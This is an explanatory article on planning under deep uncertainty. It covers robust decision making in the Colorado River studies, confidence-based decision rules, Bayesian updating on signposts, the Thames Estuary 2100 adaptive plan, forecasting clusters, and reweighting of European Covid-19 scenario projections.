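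| Policy | Futures in which it fails | Doubling time below which it fails, if restrictions take 14 days to work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait two weeks | 51% | 17.7 days |
| Wait one week | 30% | 13.2 days |
| Act now | 11% | 8.8 days |

A common algorithm describes the futures in which the two-week wait fails. It starts with a box containing every future and repeatedly trims off the slice with the fewest failures. It might stop at "doubling time under 22 days". That box contains almost all the failures, but 29% of the futures in it are successes. If the algorithm trims further, to 13 days, every future in the box is a failure, but the box contains only 56% of all the failures. Analysts have to choose between a condition that catches more failures and one that raises fewer false alarms.

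A combined quantity, the total delay from today until restrictions take effect measured in doubling times, does better than either box. The policy fails whenever this delay exceeds about 1.6 doubling times, because the number of patients has then more than tripled. People in Parker and colleagues' experiments accepted combinations like this one, whose parts belong together.

The analysts can now revise the policy so that the government acts at once if patient numbers are doubling in less than 22 days, and otherwise waits. The revised policy fails in about the same 11% of futures as acting now, but in the 29% of futures with the slowest growth it avoids two weeks of restrictions that might prove unnecessary. The remaining failures combine very fast growth with restrictions that are slow to work. Since the government cannot act earlier than today, the next revision would have to add beds.

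Analysts can also use computers to challenge their own conclusions. In an early study of climate policy, RAND researchers compared carbon taxes with clean-technology subsidies in 1,611 futures. A combination of the two seemed the most robust choice, but the analysis had examined only six of the model's 30 uncertain quantities. The researchers then had an algorithm search the other 24 for a plausible future that contradicted their conclusion, and it found none.

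### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's main dams, and the seven states that share the river completed a study that used robust decision making. They modelled the river to 2060 under 23,508 futures, which combined different river flows, levels of demand and operating rules.

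One of their goals was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Scenario discovery showed that existing management was likely to miss this goal if the river both averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and went through an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The team then tested packages of conservation, water recycling and desalination. In each package, the model added the next measure on a list when reservoir levels or recent flows fell too low.

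The warning was useful because the Colorado River averaged only 12.4 million acre-feet a year from 2000 to 2024. The main rules for operating its reservoirs expire at the end of 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation used a similar analysis to compare replacements. According to the bureau's documents, scientists expect less water but do not agree on how likely different flows are.

The agency therefore tested each option against 400 possible sequences of river flow. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) lists where they came from:

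| Source of the flow sequences | Number |
|---|---|
| Records since 1988, replayed from different starting years | 36 |
| Climate models | 64 |
| A long-term decline with large swings between years | 100 |
| A reshuffled 16th-century drought | 50 |
| Climate-model flows in the order of wet and dry years seen in the distant past | 150 |

For the last two groups, an algorithm repeatedly chose the sequence least like those already in the set, to fill gaps. Average flows in the 400 sequences ranged from about 8 million to 20 million acre-feet a year. About half were drier than the average since 1988, and more than a quarter were drier than the average since 2000.

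The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), the draft environmental study that compared the options, found that several strategies were workable if conditions improved, but that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use might not stabilise the reservoirs. No option in the draft was robust in every future.

Critics immediately suggested revisions. The water researcher Brad Udall told the Sentinel Colorado that one option did poorly mainly because it limited cuts to 2.1 million acre-feet a year. He said it would perform much like the two better options with a limit of 3 or 4 million. If he is right, the poor result reflected that limit more than the idea behind the option.

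The final study also used 400 flow sequences, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software the agency uses to model the river. In July, Snider (2026) called the government's approach cautious in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with 'draconian' cuts for Arizona*, but reported that it could still lead to a legal fight. In August, the Interior Department (2026), the agency's parent department, adopted a ten-year framework with a broad range of possible operations, but set operating guidelines only for 2027 and 2028.

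A robust analysis would tend to support short-lived rules within a flexible framework. But the seven states had failed to reach a deal by the time the draft appeared, and a government without an agreement has other reasons to avoid long commitments. The analysis could show how large the cuts might have to be, but not which state should bear them.

### Which futures and which options

The most common objection to robust decision making is that its results depend on which futures analysts include. In the hospital example, waiting two weeks failed in 51% of the futures tested. If the analysts had also tested doubling times of up to 49 days, it would have failed in only 25%. The epidemic would have been no less dangerous, because these percentages are shares of the futures tested, not probabilities of failure.

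The Colorado analysis shows how hard it is to keep judgements of probability out of that list. Before choosing the last 150 flow sequences, the agency removed 996 very wet ones from a collection of 5,600 because it considered the high flows "dubious" and did not want them to make the set wetter. This was sensible in a drying basin, but calling a flow dubious is a judgement about how likely it is. Others complained, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*, that the flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change, although 100 of the sequences included a long-term decline.

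The conditions in which a policy fails are more reliable than the percentage of futures in which it fails. Waiting two weeks, for example, fails when the total delay exceeds 1.6 doubling times. If analysts add more slow epidemics to their set of futures, the percentage of failures falls but that condition stays the same. They will miss such a condition only if no future in the set meets it, so a wide set helps them find weaknesses. It becomes a problem when they count successes, because counting treats every future as equally likely, as some researchers once did with the IPCC's emissions scenarios.

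Minimax regret has a similar weakness, because its choice depends on which other options are listed. Suppose an official adds a fourth option to the minister's original list, closing borders and most workplaces immediately. It costs 70 in a mild epidemic and 20 in a severe one. Neither the worst-case rule nor minimax regret would select it, but it lowers the best possible cost in a severe epidemic from 40 to 20. The largest regret from waiting therefore rises from 20 to 40, while the largest regret from acting now stays at 30. Minimax regret switches from waiting to acting now because of an option that the minister will not take.

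Defenders of the rule can answer that regret is supposed to measure missed opportunities. If the government could have closed the borders, a minister who waited missed more. The answer is fair in that case, but the rule still gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the list of options. A careful analyst would leave out options the government could not carry out and check whether removing any single option changes the result. Comparing options by expected cost avoids the problem, since adding an option never changes how two others compare.

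### Adjusting caution to the stakes

The worst-case rule can select an option with a much higher expected cost than the alternative. If a severe epidemic has only a 1% chance of occurring, the expected cost is 30.1 for acting now and 1 for doing nothing, but the rule still selects acting now. Dropping the rule altogether, however, would mean relying on a single probability that the minister may have good reason to distrust.

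*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) uses a theory by Brian Hill to develop a rule between these extremes. Advisers first give a series of ranges for the probability, each wider than the last and held with more confidence. The decision-maker then judges how much is at stake and how much confidence that requires. They take the narrowest range that meets the requirement, work out each option's expected cost at the probability in that range least favourable to it, and choose the option with the lowest result.

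For the minister's original decision, the advisers might give the following ranges.

| Confidence required | Probability that the epidemic is severe | Highest expected cost: act now | Wait | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 33 | 21.5 | 30 | Wait |
| Medium | 0.2 to 0.5 | 35 | 32.5 | 50 | Wait |
| High | 0.05 to 0.7 | 37 | 43.5 | 70 | Act now |

This rule is equivalent to the expected-cost rule when there is a single probability, and to the worst-case rule when the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The minister's caution depends on how wide a range the stakes justify.

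Roussos and colleagues developed the approach with hurricane insurance in mind. In their simplified example, an insurer prices a $100,000 policy that pays out if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. Estimates of the probability from ten models range from 0.61% to 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. Insurers told the team that they often distrusted such averages and raised them by an arbitrary factor. The table shows the minimum price if the insurer sells 20 policies and spreads the cost of its capital across them.

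| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $970 |
| Average doubled for safety | 1.44% | $1,690 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $1,010 |

The insurer in the example judges that its stakes require medium confidence, which gives a range of 0.68% to 0.76%. Its price includes a margin for disagreement between the models but is 40% below the price with the arbitrary safety factor. Roussos and colleagues see consistency as a further advantage, because the same standard of caution applies to every contract.

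The confidence approach is harder to use in a new epidemic, where the stakes are very high and the evidence is thin. The required range may be so wide that the rule gives much the same answer as the worst-case rule. Someone also has to decide how wide each range should be. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley criticises existing theories for taking the size of the set of projections as given when it has to be determined. The confidence approach still requires that judgement, but the decision-maker has to state it. Roussos and colleagues suggest that public and political debate could set the level of caution for government decisions.

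### Asking modellers what they believe

A minister can match confidence to stakes only if advisers say how far they trust their models. The philosopher James Nguyen (2024) argues in *Confidence in Covid-19 models* that British advisers did not do this properly in March 2020. Nguyen examines the Imperial College paper that projected that hospitals would be overwhelmed. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody responded to the epidemic, with a range of 410,000 to 550,000 depending on how contagious the virus was assumed to be.

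That range came only from runs of one model. The model left out care homes and essential workers who had to keep travelling, so its results could have been far off even with the right value for contagiousness. A note on the government's website warned that the results were not a forecast, but it gave ministers no idea how far reality might differ from them.

Nguyen wants modellers to report what they think and why, not just their models' results, as the IPCC does. For the IPCC's highest emissions pathway, about 90% of climate-model runs gave 2.6°C to 4.8°C of warming by the end of the century. Because the IPCC knew that the models shared certain flaws, it called this range only "likely", or at least 66% probable. The epidemic modellers could similarly have widened their range, stated their confidence in it and explained their reasons.

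Hill's rule would be a natural next step, though Nguyen mentions it only briefly, as one way to report the results of several models. *Climate Change Assessments*, by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, examines how a formal decision rule could use the IPCC's confidence ratings.

One objection is that these adjustments substitute a modeller's opinion for a calculation that anyone can repeat. Nguyen replies that building a model already involves many such opinions, and that a stated adjustment is easier to challenge than one hidden in the code. This is a good defence of openness, but it doesn't show that the adjusted figures would be more accurate, and in a new epidemic there is no record to check them against.

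Critics could also object that there was no time for this in March 2020. Nguyen points out that it would have required no new data or computing, and that the team already knew some of its model's limits from using an earlier version for influenza.

The most serious worry is that admitting more doubt would have delayed action. Nguyen answers that modellers can usually be more confident in a wider range, and that a wide range can still justify immediate action. If advisers in the minister's original decision had been highly confident only that the probability of a severe epidemic was between 0.6 and 0.95, acting immediately would still have had the lowest expected cost, because the whole range is above 0.56.

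## Using new data to choose among scenarios

One of the minister's options was to wait two weeks for data. Waiting helps only if the minister knows what the data could show and how to respond. Scenario modellers usually publish each set of results once, so as new figures arrive, somebody has to work out which scenario is unfolding and whether the plan should change.

### Updating a scenario's probability

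Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new data should change a probability. It is simplest to write with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if severe ÷ probability of the data if mild)

Suppose the minister's advisers give a severe epidemic a 30% chance, or odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, which is about 0.43. The next two weeks of data are four times as likely in a severe epidemic as in a mild one. Multiplying the odds by four gives about 1.71, so the new probability is 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or about 63%.

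The factor of four comes from the scenarios' forecasts. Suppose hospitals initially admit 200 patients a day. After two weeks, the models expect about 300 a day in the mild scenario and 400 in the severe one, with possible outcomes in each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50. If hospitals then admit 385 patients a day, that count is about four times as likely under the severe scenario as under the mild one. A count of 350 would be equally likely under both, so it would not change their relative probabilities.

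In the minister's original decision, acting at once had the lowest expected cost when the probability of a severe epidemic was above about 56%. If the costs are the same two weeks later, a probability of 63% is enough to justify restrictions. The advisers can also calculate beforehand the threshold at which the decision would change, which here is about 377 admissions a day. Daily admissions are then a signpost, a quantity chosen in advance to show which scenario is unfolding or when a plan should change.

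Advisers who start from different probabilities will still differ after seeing the same data.

| Starting probability of a severe epidemic | After the first data | After a second, equally strong set |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% |

Before the data arrived, everyone in this group would have waited. After the first set, some of their estimates are above 56% and others below, so they disagree about what to do. The second set raises all the estimates above 56%, provided it is new evidence. If it consists mostly of late reports on the same patients, multiplying by four again counts those patients twice.

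### When the update misleads

The calculation is reliable only if the models' ranges are accurate. If the standard deviation should have been 100 instead of 50, a count of 385 is only 1.4 times as likely in a severe epidemic, and the probability of a severe epidemic rises from 30% to 38% instead of 63%. This is a realistic mistake, given how overconfident single models were in the US scenario hub.

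Early data may also not distinguish the scenarios. After one week, steady growth would bring admissions to about 245 a day in the mild scenario and 283 in the severe one. With a standard deviation of 40, even a count of 283 would raise the severe scenario's probability only from 30% to 40%. The Bank of England's scenarios A and B were similarly hard to tell apart in 2026. If an official demands a clear answer from such data, the answer will depend mostly on chance.

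Updating is most dangerous when the future resembles none of the scenarios. Suppose hospitals admit 600 patients a day after two weeks. Bayes' rule then gives the severe scenario a probability of more than 99.9%, because 600 is even less likely in the mild one. But 600 is four standard deviations above what the severe scenario predicted, so both scenarios are probably wrong. The rule divides all the probability among the listed scenarios, however badly they fit the data. Advisers should therefore check whether the data are plausible under the leading scenario before announcing that it is correct, and should reserve some probability for "something else".

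### Plans with thresholds

For decisions that unfold over decades, planners can prepare a sequence of actions and use new data to decide when to take each one. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposed a method for making such plans under deep uncertainty. The planner sets a long-term vision, commits to some actions now, and sets up a framework for choosing later ones.

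Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) explain in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* that each action eventually reaches an adaptation tipping point, at an uncertain date, when conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets the plan's objectives. Suppose a town's sea wall gives enough protection until the sea has risen by 40 centimetres. The wall will last 80 years if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, but only 40 if it rises 10. Because the 40-centimetre limit is the same in both scenarios, the town can plan around it and monitor the sea level.

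The planner then draws the possible sequences of actions like a metro map. Each line is an action and ends at that action's tipping point, where the town has to change to another line. The town might raise the wall first and build a tidal barrier later, or go straight to the barrier. The map also shows which early choices would rule out later ones, such as allowing houses on the only site where a barrier could go. The town uses adaptation signals to decide when to start the next action or reconsider the plan.

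### The Thames Estuary plan

London has had a plan of this kind since 2012. The Thames Barrier is a row of movable gates across the river that the Environment Agency, a public body, closes when a very high tide threatens the city. The agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), says that the barrier and 330 kilometres of other defences protect 1.42 million people. It tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* says that officials check indicators every five years and update the plan every ten.

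Each wall's required height is fixed for each stage, and only the deadlines can change. The first full update changed several deadlines, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Action | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
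| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the new or upgraded barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |

One of the plan's thresholds is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. Beyond that, engineers would have too little time for maintenance, and the gates might fail when needed. Raising the walls upstream lets the agency leave the gates open for more high tides, so the number of closures helps determine when that work is due.

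However, closures are a noisy signpost. The barrier closed 50 times in the year from mid-2013, but it closed more than ten times in only two other years up to mid-2020. The 2021 review found no statistically significant upward trend. Raising the walls in response to one bad winter would have been too early, and waiting for a significant trend might delay the work too long. The Environment Agency therefore uses projections of spring tide heights to estimate when closures will reach the limit.

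Sea level is a steadier signpost, but it does not yet show which scenario will occur. At Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, a rate comparable to that in the highest official scenario. That scenario reaches a total rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, so the sea would have to rise about three and a half times as fast, on average, after 2018 to match it. The agency warned against assuming that the match would continue, but it still used the highest scenario to set deadlines and tested the plan against others.

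Short-term forecasts affect this long-term plan. The agency uses forecasts of each tide to decide whether to close the gates, and if it is unsure, it closes them as a precaution. Those extra closures count towards the limit of 50. The plan assumes that by 2040 every forecast of a high tide will be accurate to within 20 centimetres. If they are less accurate, the upstream walls may have to be raised sooner. One option for the barrier, letting flood water into four areas of marsh, would also require more reliable forecasts than the agency has now, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

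Keeping options open also has a disadvantage. The agency is considering seven options, four of which have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for all of them, and land in the estuary is in high demand.

### How much warning a plan needs

A threshold is useful only if crossing it leaves enough time to respond. Count the days from the moment the signpost really reaches its threshold. Officials see the figure after the reporting delay, then take time to decide, and their action takes time to work. The response is effective once all three periods have passed. If the harm begins before then, the plan has failed, so it needs

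warning time > reporting delay + time to decide + time to act

where the warning time runs from the crossing of the threshold to the start of the harm.

In an epidemic that is doubling steadily, planners can turn this condition into a number of patients:

threshold < capacity ÷ 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose, as before, that hospitals have 500 patients with the virus and can staff 1,500 beds. Reports take three days, ministers need four days to decide, and restrictions take 14 days to stop the growth, a total of 21 days.

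| Doubling time | Highest safe threshold | Time left to cross it, with 500 patients today |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 187 patients | None; it passed about 10 days ago |
| 14 days | 530 patients | About 1 day |
| 28 days | 891 patients | About 23 days |

A fixed threshold of 530 patients would therefore trigger restrictions too late in the first epidemic, at the right time in the second and unnecessarily early in the third. A better rule would combine the number of patients with how fast that number is growing.

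Waiting to confirm that a rise is real adds to the delay. If ministers want another week of data, the threshold in the second epidemic falls from 530 to 375, which the hospitals have already passed. During England's reopening in 2021, ministers could allow four weeks for data after each step because they controlled when the next step came. A government facing a new wave does not control the timing, so it may have to accept some false alarms.

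The condition also explains why the Thames deadlines moved. A barrier that has to work by 2070 needs a decision by 2050 if planning and building take 20 years, and by 2040 if they take 30. The Environment Agency moved the decision to 2040 to allow enough time for planning and approval. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to 10 to 15 years. Officials had learned more about how long their own work takes, which can matter as much as new information about sea level.

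In August 2026 the warning time appeared to shrink. The Greenwich Wire (2026), summarising a report in the Financial Times, reported that senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. The officials expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion.

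| New barrier needed by | Latest decision if it takes 20 years | Latest decision if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 2030 | 2020 |

The published deadline of 2040 is too late in three of the six cases, and in one of them the right date has already passed. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that some people in the agency doubt that the upstream walls can be raised as planned, because the work depends on so many landowners. If that work is delayed, the barrier will have to close more often.

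Critics had already objected to the wait. *Before the flood*, a Guardian article, quotes the hydrologist Hannah Cloke as saying that London got its present barrier 31 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it. The agency replied that it would reappraise the options by 2030 and decide by 2040, in time for 2070. This schedule is sound if 2070 is the right deadline. Deciding early would also be risky, because the agency might spend £20 billion on a design that turns out to be too small or larger than London needs. While it waits, the agency can secure land, finish designs and seek approvals, so that it can act faster once it decides. This makes waiting safer. Governments can prepare for epidemics in the same way by drafting restrictions and support payments in advance.

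### Forecasting the signposts

Another way to gain time is to forecast changes in the signpost instead of waiting for them. In the most developed proposal, *A Better Crystal Ball*, the policy scholar Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock (2020) argue that scenarios give too wide a view of the future to guide policy, while forecasts of single events are too narrow. They suggest attaching a cluster of short-term questions to each scenario and asking skilled forecasters for the probability of each answer.

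Scoblic and Tetlock's main example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050: Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding China. They say that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, so nobody can usefully forecast 2050 directly. But forecasters can estimate the chances of nearer events that would be more likely on the way to one scenario than to another. For Triumphant China, their suggested questions included whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023.

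Each question has to pass the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China threaten American interests?" fails this test. The questions in a cluster should also cover different subjects, so that one misleading event does not determine the conclusion. If forecasts across the whole cluster start moving in the same direction, the government has a reason to review its strategy before any of the events has happened.

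American intelligence agencies have long used lists of warning signs. In the early 1960s, officials listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might precede an attack by the Soviet bloc. Scoblic and Tetlock think such lists are weak because people who have imagined a scenario tend to see signs of it everywhere, and because people are poor at recognising which events matter. In a study they cite of almost two million State Department cables from the 1970s, diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they were reporting. Asking precise questions and recording probabilities for the answers makes both errors less likely.

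It is hard to judge how much each answer should change the probability of a distant scenario. Suppose analysts gave Triumphant China a 25% probability, and growth above 10% in 2023 had a 15% chance if China was heading for that scenario and a 2% chance otherwise. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" would have raised the scenario's probability to 71%, but a "no" would have lowered it only to 22%. China's economy grew by about 5% that year, so on these invented figures analysts would have learned almost nothing from the question. Scoblic and Tetlock themselves say that questions able to disprove a hypothesis are often the most informative, and this one could do little to disprove Triumphant China.

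Someone has to estimate the 15% and the 2%, and there is no record to check them against. Forecasters can build a track record on the short-term questions within a year or two, but nobody will know until 2050 whether the questions pointed to the right scenario. The method suits an epidemic better, because a health agency could learn both the answers and which scenario they belonged to within the same season. It could ask whether a new variant will make up half of samples by a given date, or whether admissions in the capital will double within three weeks.

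The article describes no trial of question clusters, but it says intelligence agencies have occasionally used forecasting tournaments to inform their estimates. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version of the method on its public forecasting platform, Foretell. CSET's *Future Indices* describes how its researchers chose measurable quantities that bear on broad ideas, such as tension between the United States and China, and combined the forecasts for them. This think tank experiment mainly tested whether the method could be run, rather than whether it improved a decision.

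Forecasting a signpost gives earlier warning only as far ahead as the forecast is reliable. A reliable two-week forecast of bed demand would give the minister two more weeks of warning. But a signpost often crosses its threshold just as a wave takes off, which is when the Covid-19 forecasts were least accurate.

### Reweighting the models' own curves

A more automatic method uses incoming data to reweight the scenarios' results. Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, using projections from the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub. In June 2022 the hub had defined four scenarios, which paired an autumn booster for either people over 60 or all adults with either high or low vaccine effectiveness.

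Most hubs had asked teams for a set of quantiles for each week, which do not show whether a model's high value for October belongs to the same simulated epidemic as its high value for December. The European hub began collecting trajectories instead. Each trajectory is one complete simulated epidemic, with a single value for every week, so analysts can compare it with the real epidemic as it develops. Analysts can also use trajectories to answer questions that weekly quantiles cannot, such as how often the total over the projection period exceeded that of the preceding year, which it did in 10% of the trajectories.

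The researchers used 5,920 trajectories from five teams, covering cases and deaths in Belgium and the Netherlands and cases in Spain. From the fourth week of data onwards, they did the following each week:

1. They measured each trajectory's average absolute error against all the data so far.
2. They gave each trajectory a weight equal to one divided by that error.
3. They combined the weighted trajectories for each country and outcome into a new projection of the remaining weeks, ignoring which model or scenario each had come from.

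If three trajectories have missed by an average of 10, 20 and 40 cases, for instance, their weights are 57%, 29% and 14%.

Reweighting improved the projections only slightly, to a median relative score of 0.99, where 1 is the score of the same trajectories with equal weights. With all 31 weeks of data the median improved to 0.77, but by then it was March 2023 and the winter was almost over. With only a few weeks of data, reweighting made no difference or made the projections worse. The results also varied by place and outcome.

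| Projection | Effect of reweighting |
|---|---|
| Cases in Belgium | Steady or improving after 10 weeks of data |
| Cases and deaths in the Netherlands | Steady or improving after 17 weeks |
| Cases in Spain | Worse than equal weights up to 9 weeks, better after 17, worse again after 27 |
| Deaths in Belgium | Better with fewer weeks of data; worse than equal weights between 14 and 26 |

Reweighting was better at narrowing the range. Adding eight weeks of data lowered the top of the 98% interval for cases by 5% to 30% on average. In Spain, the method gave little weight to trajectories with high case numbers throughout the winter once the data had ruled them out. A hospital could use that information even if the central estimate hardly changed.

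The choice of weights may explain part of the weak result. A trajectory with twice the average error gets half the weight, whether the average covers four weeks or thirty. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence would accumulate from week to week. If each week's data were twice as likely under one trajectory as under another, and the weeks were independent, ten weeks would favour the first by a factor of 1,024. But the weeks are far from independent, since a model that is too high in one week is usually too high in the next, so Bayesian weights that assumed independence would be overconfident. A weighting between these two might do better, but five sets of projections from one season are too few to tell.

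Because the reweighted ensemble ignores the scenario labels, it is in effect a forecast, and a minister could not use it to compare boosters for everyone with boosters for the over-60s. Sherratt and colleagues suggest that future studies could rank the trajectories from each scenario by how closely they match the data, to help show which assumptions were holding. This ranking could be misleading if some trajectories matched the data only because their errors cancelled out.

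They see reweighting as a way to keep projections useful for longer when models are slow or expensive to rerun. They also point out that no scenario defined in advance is likely to match what happens. If the epidemic moves outside the set of projected trajectories, modellers have to design new scenarios and wait weeks for the results.
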